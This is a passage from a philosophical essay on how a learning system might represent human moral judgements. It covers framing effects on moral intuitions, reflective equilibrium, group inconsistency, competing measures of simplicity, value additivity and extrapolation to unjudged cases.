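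Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's version is easier to test. It relies on framing effects, which are changes in judgement due to morally irrelevant features of how someone presents a case, such as the wording or the order of the cases. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference from other beliefs.
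2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence our moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. We ought to be aware of this influence.
5. So, in that range of circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference.

The argument does not depend on any moral theory. If someone judges an act wrong under one description but not under an equivalent one, at least one of the judgements is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. But Demaree-Cotton points out that the second step is too strong, because a framing effect that changes one judgement in a thousand would not make the rest unreliable. The argument works only if framing is sufficiently likely to determine what people judge, so the size of the effects matters.

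Even if moral judgements are unjustified, they are probably still useful as data, so it does not follow that a learner should not fit them. If one wording makes people too lenient and another too strict, a learner can collect judgements under both and look for what they have in common. This does not help with a bias that always works in the same direction, such as partiality towards one's own group. The worries about evolution and culture are therefore more serious than framing effects for a learner meant to find the truth, although they are harder to test. A learner meant to match people's actual judgements should reproduce their biases as well.

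### What the experiments found

The best-known framing effect comes from a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the people who read this description, 72% preferred the certain programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and 22% of them preferred it.

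Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. They designed a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to give expertise the best chance of making a difference. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one person's death. In Switch, the agent diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other version was either Push, in which the agent pushes a person into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which the agent drops a person there through a trapdoor.

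On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People were also more likely to rate Switch and Push the same when Push came first (45%) than when Switch did (24%). These order effects were no smaller among philosophers than among non-philosophers. The participants also chose between programmes like Tversky and Kahneman's. On the first of these problems they saw, 79% of philosophers preferred the risky programme if the description mentioned deaths, but only 32% if it mentioned lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

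Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time people spent on the trolley cases but didn't reduce the effects. Participants who were familiar with the problems, claimed expertise on them, or reported a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that philosophers are subject to such effects.

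The participants may have been responding sensibly to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the certain programme more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem, but answers there were closer to an even split. A more important limitation is that 15 seconds is a very short time for reflection. The experiment shows that a brief pause does not remove framing effects, but it is weak evidence about what a philosopher would conclude after a month's work on the trolley problem.

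Demaree-Cotton estimates how often framing changes a judgement by comparing the answers of two groups who saw different frames. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read first about a lie to a stranger and last about a lie to a friend, 88% judged the lie to the friend worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. She infers from this difference of 22 percentage points that about 22% of people would have given a different judgement in the other order. Across thirty significant effects, the average was about 20%, which leaves about 80% of judgements unchanged. She thinks this may well make moral judgements reliable enough for initial justification. She also suspects that framing matters less for everyday moral questions, since most of the experiments used strange and difficult dilemmas.

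McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) object in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that a difference between groups is not the same as the chance that a given person's judgement would change, partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the car example, 12% denied in the first order that the lie to the friend was worse. If all of them would have changed their minds in the second order, 34% must have changed in the other direction to produce a net difference of 22 points. The share of people who would change is therefore between 22% and 46%. For a similar reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to show both frames to the same people.

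Framing makes fewer judgements wrong than it changes, because a judgement that changes with the frame is right under one frame and wrong under the other. If the two frames are equally common, framing makes half of the changeable judgements wrong. Demaree-Cotton's 20% then corresponds to an error rate of 10%, and the upper limit of 46% for the car example corresponds to 23%. Other mistakes would add to these rates.

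McDonald and colleagues also combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, but covered only wordings that stress gains or losses, not the order of cases. In experiments that compared different groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.22. If judgements follow a bell curve and the cut-off for approval lies halfway between the groups' averages, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% of one group and 40% of the other would approve of an act. An effect of 0.22 means about 54% and 46%.

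McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. Their criticism of her method is sound, but the corrected average effect is small, and effects varied widely between experiments. As they say, how much unreliability we can tolerate depends on the stakes. The evidence supports giving verdicts on contested dilemmas less weight and checking them under more than one description, but not discarding moral judgements altogether.

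The way researchers ask for moral judgements can also change the answers. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants in total. When people rated acts separately, they judged directly killing one person to save many worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they considered the two acts together, they judged the indirect killing worse. A learner trained on separate ratings could therefore rank these acts in the opposite order from one trained on comparisons, even if both sets of judgements came from the same people.

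Huemer would also keep relying on intuitions, but he would use the sceptical challenges to identify the most trustworthy ones, which he thinks are often abstract and formal. An example might be the transitivity of "better than", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* includes among claims that people may find intuitive. A representation built on such principles could differ greatly from common-sense verdicts.

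But framing also affects judgements about principles. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the earlier cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in another. The later experiment did not reproduce this result, but 60% of its non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop, even though the doctrine treats the two cases alike. These results do not refute Huemer, because double effect is a less formal principle than transitivity. But transitivity also has critics, including Larry Temkin.

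### Reflective equilibrium

If both verdicts and principles can be mistaken, we could use each to correct the other. Nelson Goodman proposed this for the rules of inductive reasoning: we change a rule if it licenses an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and called the goal reflective equilibrium. He started from considered judgements, which people make confidently and in conditions that favour good judgement. This excludes judgements people make when they are frightened or stand to gain from the answer. Norman Daniels describes the process as working back and forth between judgements about cases, principles and relevant theoretical considerations, revising any of these until they cohere.

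Imagine a landlord who thinks it permissible to turn away tenants of a certain religion. He also believes that one may treat people differently only if they differ in a relevant way, and he thinks these tenants do, because he believes they pay late. When he checks his records, he finds that they pay on time. His verdict now conflicts with his principle, so under the method he must revise something. If he gives up the verdict, he changes the data that his principles had to fit.

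Reflective equilibrium can give people reason to abandon a prejudice, so critics are too quick to complain that it only makes prejudices tidier. In the example, the landlord's own principle and a fact about rent give him such a reason. Evidence about framing effects can also give people reason to distrust some of their verdicts. But the landlord could instead restore coherence by rejecting his principle, and nothing in the method forbids this if he cares more about keeping these tenants out than about fairness. The method can expose a prejudice only if it conflicts with something else the person accepts. A realist should therefore regard reflective equilibrium as a fallible way to look for the truth. An anti-realist who identifies rightness with the outcome of reflection has to accept that outcome, whatever it is, or demand better reflection.

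Allowing the data to be revised also makes correctness harder to measure. A learner could reduce its error rate to zero by discarding every verdict that its principles do not fit. Preventing this requires an independent reason for each revision, or at least a penalty for departing from the initial judgements, as in formal models of the method.

### Judgements that survive counter-arguments

Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, try to make the idea of a reflective judgement precise enough to test. They begin with a person, a set of propositions about which she wants to make up her mind, and the set of all arguments that might bear on them. One argument trumps another if she thinks it makes the other ineffective. Whether she thinks so can vary with her perspective, which includes the arguments she has in mind and even her mood. They then define three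 terms:

- An argument is *decisive* if no argument trumps it from any of her perspectives.
- A proposition is *justifiable* if a decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition is *untenable* if, for every argument that supports it, there is a decisive argument that trumps it from all of her perspectives.

A person's deliberated judgement is the set of justifiable propositions. Suppose a doctor thinks she may withhold a diagnosis because the news would distress the patient. A colleague objects that distress is no reason to withhold information people need to make their own decisions. The doctor accepts this, but then learns that the patient has asked not to be told. She can now argue that withholding the diagnosis both spares him distress and respects his decision. If no further argument would ever trump this one in her eyes, it is decisive, and "I may withhold the diagnosis" belongs to her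 deliberated judgement. It belonged there even before she learned of his request, provided that the set of arguments included this one.

Two incompatible propositions can both be justifiable if equally good arguments support them. A learner that must choose one verdict would then go beyond what the person's deliberated judgement settles.

Nobody can put a person through every possible perspective, so we cannot observe her deliberated judgement directly. Cailloux and Meinard therefore propose a test that uses only her answers to questions about pairs of arguments. A model passes if she agrees that its arguments support its conclusions, if it has a reply she accepts to any counter-argument she finds effective, and if it has a rebuttal she accepts to any argument for a proposition it leaves out. They prove that, under four conditions, at least one model passes and every model that passes captures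 her deliberated judgement exactly.

Two of the conditions exclude endless chains of counter-arguments and arguments with infinitely many rebuttals. Another ensures that someone can always build the answer to a rebuttal into the original argument, as the doctor did. The fourth, answerability, is more demanding. It requires that if a person wavers over whether one argument trumps another, some further argument trumps the first. A person who wavers only because of her mood or the wording may violate this condition. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied changes in verdicts, not in how people compare arguments, but their results suggest that such wavering could be common. Since every standard in the framework is the person's own, a sufficiently stubborn bigot's deliberated judgement could still be bigoted.

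### When a group contradicts itself

A learner often has to match the judgements of a group, and a group can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem for groups that vote on linked questions. Suppose three doctors vote on whether withholding a diagnosis would deceive a patient, whether deceiving a patient is always impermissible, and whether withholding the diagnosis is impermissible.

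| | Withholding would deceive the patient | Deceiving a patient is always impermissible | Withholding is impermissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| Second doctor | yes | no | no |
| Third doctor | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each doctor's answers are consistent. The second thinks that some deception is permissible, and the third thinks that withholding would not be deceptive. But the majority accepts that withholding would deceive the patient and that deceiving a patient is always impermissible, while denying that withholding is impermissible. Any consistent representation that answers all three questions must therefore get at least one of the majority judgements wrong.

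List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. For linked questions like these, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent individual judgements, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way.

The conflict arises here because the learner has to match the group's views on the reasons as well as its permissibility verdicts. Matching the verdicts alone would create no conflict, because a rightness function can contain any combination of them. The hospital could adopt the majority's answers to the first two questions and derive the third, but it would then forbid withholding, which two of its three doctors consider permissible. Or it could let the doctors vote on the verdict alone, but it would then permit withholding without majority support for either reason for permitting it.

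## Simplicity: what is counted, and why it should count

Once the hospital has decided which judgements to match, it may find that several representations match them equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes a widely held view that scientists should, other things being equal, prefer the simpler theory. Anyone applying this advice to moral judgements has to decide what to count, because a representation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another.

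### Five measures

Utilitarianism is one way of representing moral judgements. A narrower one is the rule that you should not break a promise unless the person you made it to has released you or you made it under threat. A third, between these two in scope and style, is the list of prima facie duties that Ross (1930) proposes in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, without claiming that it is complete. The list contains fidelity (keeping promises and telling the truth), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others.

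One measure of a theory's simplicity is how many properties it treats as relevant. Dietrich and List call a theory monistic if each option has exactly one relevant property in each context, and pluralistic if some options have more. Utilitarianism is monistic because each option has only one level of total welfare. Ross's list of duties is pluralistic because keeping a promise to visit a sick friend involves both fidelity and beneficence. But in Dietrich and List's formal version of utilitarianism, "the total welfare is 10" and "the total welfare is 15" are different properties, so infinitely many properties are relevant overall. Satisficing utilitarianism needs only one, meeting its welfare threshold, yet few people would call it infinitely simpler. Counting kinds of property seems better. It gives one for utilitarianism and seven for Ross, but it requires deciding when two properties are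 of the same kind.

A second measure is whether the same properties matter in every context. They do under utilitarianism and on Ross's list, where each duty always counts but its strength depends on the circumstances. We can write the promise rule either way. In the first version, three properties matter everywhere: that an act breaks a promise, that the other person has released you, and that you made the promise under threat. In the second, only breaking a promise matters, and it matters only where there was no release and no threat. The two versions give the same verdicts, but the second has fewer relevant properties, while only the first keeps their relevance constant.

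A third measure is whether the weighing relation is separable. This means that adding the same properties to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. For any set T that overlaps neither S nor S′,

S ⊵ S′ if and only if S ∪ T ⊵ S′ ∪ T,

provided that the sets are comparable. The most familiar case is additive weighing. If w(P) is the weight of property P, then

S ⊵ S′ if and only if Σ w(P) over S ≥ Σ w(P) over S′.

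Additive weighing greatly reduces how much a learner has to store. If each of Ross's seven duties either applies or doesn't, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A learner with additive weights needs only seven numbers, while a learner without them may have to store a rank for every combination.

The promise rule is not separable if its exceptions are part of the weighing. Normally, keeping the promise outweighs breaking it, so ∅ ▷ {breaks}. If we add "released" to both sides, separability requires {released} ▷ {breaks, released}. But both acts are permissible after a release, so neither should outweigh the other. The version in which breaking a promise sometimes doesn't matter avoids this, since it only compares {breaks} with ∅.

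Ross holds that breaking a promise tends to make an act wrong, whatever else is true of it, but this doesn't guarantee separability. Suppose an act supported only by fidelity scores 3 and an act supported only by gratitude scores 2, but adding beneficence to each raises the scores to 4 and 5. Beneficence counts in favour of both acts, yet it reverses their order. Ross thinks no principle takes us from the prima facie duties to an overall verdict, and he compares the final judgement to judging a poem's beauty. His list therefore leaves open whether the verdict is a sum of the duties' weights.

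We could also count exceptions, or measure the length of the shortest statement of a theory in some language. Utilitarianism has no exceptions and the promise rule has two. Ross's duties have none, because one duty can outweigh another without being listed as an exception to it. His list fits in a paragraph, but it does not settle conflicts between duties.

| Measure | Utilitarianism | Ross's list | Promise rule, exceptions in relevance | Promise rule, exceptions in weighing |
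|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of relevant property | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance varies with context | no | no | yes | no |
| Weighing is separable | yes | left open | yes | no |
| Exceptions | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortest statement | a short sentence | a paragraph, without weights | a longer sentence | a longer sentence |

Utilitarianism does well on all five measures but badly on another. Velasco, in *Ockham's Razors*, describes an early proposal by the philosopher Elliott Sober that a theory is simpler the less information we must add to it to answer the questions that interest us. If the question is whether I may break a particular promise, we must add only two facts to the promise rule, about release and threats. To utilitarianism we must add a forecast of what every available option would do to everyone's welfare. Sober later gave up the idea that simplicity means the same thing in every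 problem.

Metaphysicians have similar trouble. David Lewis accepted a possibly infinite number of concrete worlds so that he could define possibility, while his opponents accept only one world and leave possibility undefined. Lewis's theory therefore has fewer basic concepts but more things. In *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, Bradley (2017) says there is no clear method for trading off such kinds of simplicity. In *A Puzzle About Parsimony*, Finocchiaro (2020) thinks metaphysicians should give more weight to having fewer concepts. This is also the kind of simplicity most relevant to a learner storing moral judgements.

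### Short to state, hard to apply

A short principle can take a very long time to apply. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If each ingredient has a fixed taste value and the values add up, you can make the best salad by checking each ingredient once and taking those with a positive value. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be delicious separately and disgusting together. If any combination can have a surprising taste, you have to compare every possible salad. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years at one salad per second.

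A charity that wants to maximise welfare has the same problem if it can fund any combination of thirty projects and the projects interact, as when a clinic does more good if there is a road to it. "Choose the best combination" is still a one-line instruction. Stenseke classifies the salad problem as NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems quickly. By contrast, a list of a million verdicts is long, but a computer can look up any of them almost at once.

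Stenseke argues that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics are intractable, especially if we insist on perfect solutions, so intractability is not a special weakness of utilitarianism. The charity might still find a very good combination in an afternoon. Utilitarians can add that their principle explains what makes acts right and was never meant as a decision method. That is a good defence of the theory, but a learner needs something that produces verdicts. If the learner has to add shortcuts to the principle, we should count them when we ask how simple its representation is.

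### The words we count in

All of these measures depend on the vocabulary. The promise rule loses both exceptions if we replace "promise" with "binding promise", defined as a promise that was made without threats and from which the promiser has not been released. We can also turn any pluralistic theory into a monistic one, as Dietrich and List do, by replacing each combination of relevant properties with a single new property, such as "keeps a promise, injures someone and does nothing else that matters". Each act then has exactly one relevant property. Ross's seven duties would become up to 128 properties, so the theory becomes simpler on one measure by using a much larger vocabulary.

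Nelson Goodman's example of "grue" shows that the problem affects even ordinary predictions. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well and are equally short, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

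We can construct a moral equivalent. Call a statement a drie if someone makes it before 2030 and it is a lie, or makes it later and it is truthful. "Dries are wrong" fits all our verdicts about past lies and is as short as "lies are wrong", but it implies that telling the truth is wrong from 2030 on. We can't rule out "drie" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose people grew up with "drie" and its opposite, "druth", which covers truthful statements before 2030 and lies afterwards. They would have to define a lie as a drie before 2030 or a druth afterwards, so for them "lie" would be the word that mentions a date.

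People do use moral vocabulary that hides arbitrary distinctions, even if nobody is likely to use "drie". The prejudiced landlord, for example, could define a "suitable tenant" as someone who pays on time and does not belong to the religion he dislikes. His principle, "let to suitable tenants", is then short and has no exceptions.

We could partly prevent such tricks by adding the length of a new word's definition to the length of the theory. "Dries are wrong" then counts as longer in English than "lies are wrong", and the landlord's second condition adds to the length of his theory. A new word can still make a theory shorter overall if many principles use it. But the length still depends on the vocabulary we started with. For general-purpose programming languages, changing the language provably changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a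 translator. That amount is small relative to very long programs, but it could easily exceed the difference in length between two short moral theories.

Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a record of successful use in predictions, as "green" has and "grue" does not. But people also used words such as "infidel" and "savage" in moral judgements for a long time, so we would have to decide which uses were successful.

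Another option is to admit only natural properties, those that mark real similarities between things. Green things seem to resemble one another more than grue things do. It is less clear how to apply this to ethics. A spoken promise, a signed contract and a nod at an auction have little in common physically. They resemble one another because they create similar obligations, so we need some moral judgement to recognise the similarity. We can still use confident judgements to choose the vocabulary and then apply it to harder cases, but because the vocabulary depends on moral judgements, simplicity cannot be a neutral criterion for choosing between moral outlooks.

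Salience to humans is easier to study, because researchers can ask which features people notice and remember. Requiring salience would exclude "drie", and a learner that used salient properties could explain its verdicts in terms people understand. But people readily notice skin colour and accent, and often overlook harms spread thinly over many strangers. Salience is therefore a better guide to what people's judgements depend on than to what they should depend on. Dietrich and List's remaining suggestion is that the admissible properties might have to be simple, but we need the properties before we can measure simplicity.

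### Are simpler theories likelier to be true?

Once we have agreed on a vocabulary, one reason to prefer simpler theories is that they may be more likely to be true. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) considers four explanations of why this might hold in science and argues that none extends naturally to the philosophical debates he examines.

One argument for treating simplicity as a mark of truth is that scientists prefer simple theories and science has a good track record. Moral philosophy has no comparable record of agreed results or successful predictions. Bradley thinks the argument is circular even for science, since we have to appeal to simplicity, or something like it, to rule out the possibility that science only appears to succeed.

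A more mathematical explanation starts from the fact that there is a simplest possible theory but no most complex one. The probabilities of all the levels of complexity must add up to 1, so they must approach zero as complexity increases without limit. But Huemer points out that they don't have to fall from the start. Someone could consistently think seven basic duties more likely than one, as long as she thinks a million very unlikely.

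Complex theories may also be more numerous. If every level of complexity has the same total probability, each theory gets a smaller share at a level with more theories. Bradley defends this argument with an example about types of substance. If there are four possible types, there are four theories with exactly one type and six with exactly two. But the same argument can favour a more complex theory, as it does with Ross's list. Seven candidate duties give seven theories with one duty and 21 with two, but only one with all seven. If every number of duties from one to seven is equally likely, the full list has a probability of 1/7 and each one-duty theory has only 1/49.

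We could restore the preference for simplicity by counting the ways of weighing the duties. Seven duties have 5,040 possible orders of priority, so each order would get a probability of only 1/35,280. We could also follow Bradley in counting every type conceivable in advance, which would add many more candidate duties. Either is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on how we divide up the possible theories.

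Huemer finds the fourth explanation the most promising. Suppose your lamp and computer go off at the same moment. A power cut is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and an unrelated computer crash, because the two separate faults could have happened at different times. Now suppose you come home after six months and find both devices off. The power cut is still the simpler explanation, but it is no longer the better one, because the power would need to have gone out shortly before you arrived. Simplicity helped in the first case only because the simpler explanation made a more precise prediction, which came true.

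Huemer thinks this doesn't help with the two philosophical disputes he examines, over whether the mind is physical and whether properties exist in addition to objects. Either the competing theories can accommodate the same range of evidence, or nobody has yet found the evidence that would favour the simpler one. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, notes that Sober also concluded against extending the scientific grounds for simplicity to philosophy. Bradley disagrees with Huemer about the mind. If the mind is physical, every physical event must have a physical cause, whereas some forms of dualism allow exceptions. Evidence that there are no exceptions would therefore favour physicalism.

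Huemer did not test any moral theories, and the argument about precise predictions seems to work better for a learner of moral judgements, which has people's verdicts as data, than for his own examples. Suppose the learner collects ten verdicts on whether someone may break a promise to save one person, two people, and so on up to ten, from a long wait. On a threshold model, breaking the promise becomes permissible once the number is large enough. This allows only 11 patterns of verdicts, including the one in which it is never permissible. A model that treats every case separately allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each model spreads its probability evenly over the patterns it allows, a pattern that fits both has a probability of 1/11 on the threshold model and 1/1,024 on the other. Such verdicts therefore favour the threshold model by about 93 to 1.

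This is evidence that the threshold model describes people's judgements. It is evidence of moral truth only if those judgements are too, which Bradley doubts in a similar case. The argument also favours theories that exclude many patterns of verdicts, and a theory with only one value need not exclude many. If a utilitarian adjusts the definition of welfare whenever a verdict seems to conflict with utilitarianism, the theory gains no support from fitting the verdicts.

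### Explaining, teaching and special pleading

People may also prefer a simple theory because it unifies. Utilitarians offer one explanation of why we should keep promises, tell the truth and help strangers, while Ross offers several. A unified theory can also give us a way to decide what to do when these duties conflict. But it has to explain the duties correctly. Ross imagines that he could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, and he would not hesitate to keep the promise. On the view that we should simply produce the most good, the promise would make no difference. Ross complains that this view treats our neighbours only as possible beneficiaries, when they may also be our creditors, spouses or friends.

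Unification is valuable when one feature explains several kinds of verdict without being defined in terms of them. A single property is not enough, since we can always invent one that combines all of Ross's duties. If welfare explained why promises bind us, that would be a good reason to prefer utilitarianism, but Ross's example suggests that welfare is not the whole explanation.

Simple principles are also easier to teach. According to Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, we should follow the code of rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of people would have the best expected consequences. The time and effort it takes to get each new generation to accept the code count against it, so an extra exception has to do enough good to justify teaching it. R. M. Hare distinguished between the fairly simple principles people need in everyday life and the critical thinking they use to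 choose and revise them. Everyday principles have to be simple because people have limited time and information and readily find excuses.

These are strong reasons to teach simple rules, but they don't show that the standard of right and wrong is simple. Teaching a simple code could be right even by a complicated standard. How simple the code should be also depends on the learner, since a device with a large memory can store thousands of exceptions that a child would forget. The device may still need to share a simpler code with people who have to predict what it will do. For that purpose, brevity matters less than whether people can check how the rule applies. Utilitarianism can be stated briefly, but two neighbours who accept it can disagree completely about what it permits, while they can usually establish whether one of them released the other from a promise.

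A preference for simplicity can also guard against special pleading. If I can add exceptions freely, I can condemn queue-jumping and excuse my own. A penalty for each exception makes this harder. However, "except for me" is a short exception and ethical egoism is a short theory, while a fair rule about who should receive a donated kidney may need many conditions. A ban on names and words like "me" would deal with these cases better than a limit on length. It would still allow the landlord's principle, which mentions no individual. We would need to ask him why religion matters in choosing a tenant, and whether he would accept the same principle if he belonged to the excluded religion.

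### Fitting the facts

Ross introduces his view as an alternative to two simpler ones. Kant held that duties such as keeping promises allow no exceptions to relieve distress, while G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce good. Ross thinks neither view matches what we really believe, which is that promises normally come first but that a trivial promise should give way to a very great good. He says it is more important that a theory "fit the facts" than that it be simple, and by facts he means moral convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* explains that he compares the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to the sense-perceptions that serve as data for science, and thinks we should not reject them to simplify or systematise our moral thinking.

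The best reply is that some of these convictions may be mistaken, and that a simple theory can help us find out which. Scientists sometimes discard a measurement that a well-supported theory cannot explain, especially if they can see how the instrument might have failed. Ross himself accepts that some of his moral convictions are fallible opinions and claims certainty only for the most basic ones. If a simple theory fits a wide range of firm verdicts but conflicts with a verdict that changes with the wording of the case, we can reasonably doubt that verdict. But Ross seems right that simplicity alone is not enough reason to give up a firm conviction. The preference for simplicity was supposed to apply only when other things are equal, and they are not equal if one theory conflicts with something we have good reason to believe.

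In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) criticised additive weighing. He was responding to arguments like one by James Rachels, who described two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns him, and the other finds him already drowning and lets him die. Since the two men seem equally bad, Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, and so cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia. Kagan objected that such arguments depend on the unstated assumption that values add up. If they don't, a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. In Jonathan Dancy's example, illegality usually counts against an act but may even count in its favour if the act is a protest against the law.

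Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, replies that we can make values add up if we choose the parts properly. He discusses Kant's view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Suppose the values are as follows:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 2 |
| Vicious | −4 | −2 |

Happiness adds 8 to the value of a virtuous life and subtracts 2 from that of a vicious one, so we can't add a fixed value for it. But Brown points out that "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, since each implies that she is virtuous or happy. We can instead use parts that don't overlap and give them these values: not being both virtuous and happy (−8), not being both virtuous and unhappy (0), not being both vicious and unhappy (4), and not being both vicious and happy (6). A virtuous, happy person has all of these except the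 first, so the total is 0 + 4 + 6 = 10. The other three totals are also correct.

Schwarz makes a similar suggestion about someone who wants to be rich and wants to be famous, but doesn't want to be both. We can restore additivity by treating "not being both" as another thing he ultimately cares about. These replies succeed, but the new parts can add as much complexity as additivity removes. In Kant's example, we need four numbers to give the values of four kinds of life, which is no simpler than listing the values.

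A learner can respond to Kagan with fewer numbers by treating additivity as a working assumption. It can start with one weight for each of Ross's duties and add a number for a pair of duties only if the verdicts show that they interact. Even if every pair interacts, it needs 7 + 21 = 28 numbers rather than 128. If larger combinations also interact, it will need more, and in the worst case the reduction disappears.

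The complexity-of-value thesis is a more general challenge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues that human values have no short description, and that leaving out even one could be disastrous. A future with everything we value except novelty might consist of one wonderful experience repeated for ever. The philosopher William Frankena's varied list of things worth having for their own sake includes health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, none of which seems to be merely a means to the others.

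It is hard to show that a description could not be shorter, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. People have failed to reduce values to a simple formula, which is some evidence, but not proof, that no such formula exists. Whether values are complex also depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. "Friendship" is one word to someone who has had friends, but explaining it to a being with no human experience might take volumes. A moral theory can therefore be short for people and enormously long for a learner that doesn't share their concepts. Even that learner has reason to prefer the simpler of two representations that fit human values equally well, provided the simpler one doesn't leave out a value such as friendship or novelty.

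## Extrapolability: verdicts in cases nobody has judged

A representation that leaves out friendship can match every judgement in a sample of cases that involve only strangers. The omission matters when someone has to choose between helping a friend and helping a stranger. Extrapolability concerns such unjudged cases, and its three components are coverage, determinacy and accuracy.

Coverage is the share of unjudged cases in which a representation gives any verdict. Determinacy is the share of those cases in which its verdicts don't contradict one another. Accuracy is the share of its verdicts that we would endorse, by whichever standard of correctness we have adopted. "Everything is permitted" has full coverage and never contradicts itself, but it is wrong about every impermissible act. A list of past verdicts has no coverage. "Do what your parents ask" and "keep your promises" cover a large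 part of a child's life, but if her father asks her to break a promise, the rules require and forbid the same act.

A representation can gain accuracy by giving up coverage. Suppose 70 of 100 new acts are permissible. "Everything is permitted" gives correct verdicts on 70 of them and wrong verdicts on 30. A more cautious representation gives verdicts on only 40 of the acts, and 38 of those are correct, so its accuracy is 95%. It makes 28 fewer mistakes but gives 32 fewer correct verdicts. Which representation is better depends on what happens in the 60 cases that the cautious one leaves open.

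"Both are permissible" and "neither is permissible" are determinate answers. Both differ from having no answer, but a formal rule can easily hide the difference. Suppose a widow asks a learner about her husband's last hours. It could tell her the truth gently, tell her the truth bluntly, or tell her a comforting lie. It has learned that the gentle truth outweighs the blunt truth, but it has never compared either with the lie. Of the two rules described earlier for such gaps, the stricter one permits nothing here, and the other permits both the gentle truth and the lie. Dietrich and List also discuss a third rule, which permits the options that weigh at least as much as the greatest number of available options. Under that rule, only the gentle truth is permissible.

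All three rules give a definite verdict on the lie, although the learner has no information about it. To indicate this lack of information, the learner needs "no verdict" as another possible output.

### Treating like cases alike

A reasons structure reaches new cases by treating options alike if they have the same relevant properties. Suppose that on Monday someone could either keep a lunch date or drive an injured stranger to a hospital twenty minutes away, and a learner judged that she had to help the stranger. In the learner's reasons structure, only keeping a promise and helping an injured person matter, and helping outweighs promise-keeping. On Tuesday, someone else has to choose between returning a book as promised and driving an injured cyclist to a hospital an hour away. The relevant properties are the same, so he should help the cyclist.

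In their work on predicting people's choices, Dietrich and List distinguish three policies for such extensions. The *cautious* policy gives a verdict only if the new options have exactly the same admissible properties as those in some judged case. If the length of the journey is an admissible property, this policy gives no verdict about the cyclist. The *semi-courageous* policy ignores differences in irrelevant properties, such as length, but still requires a judged case with the same context properties. If the day of the week is admissible, it gives a verdict only on Mondays. The *courageous* policy also ignores any context property that has not yet affected which properties matter, so it gives a verdict on Tuesday as well.

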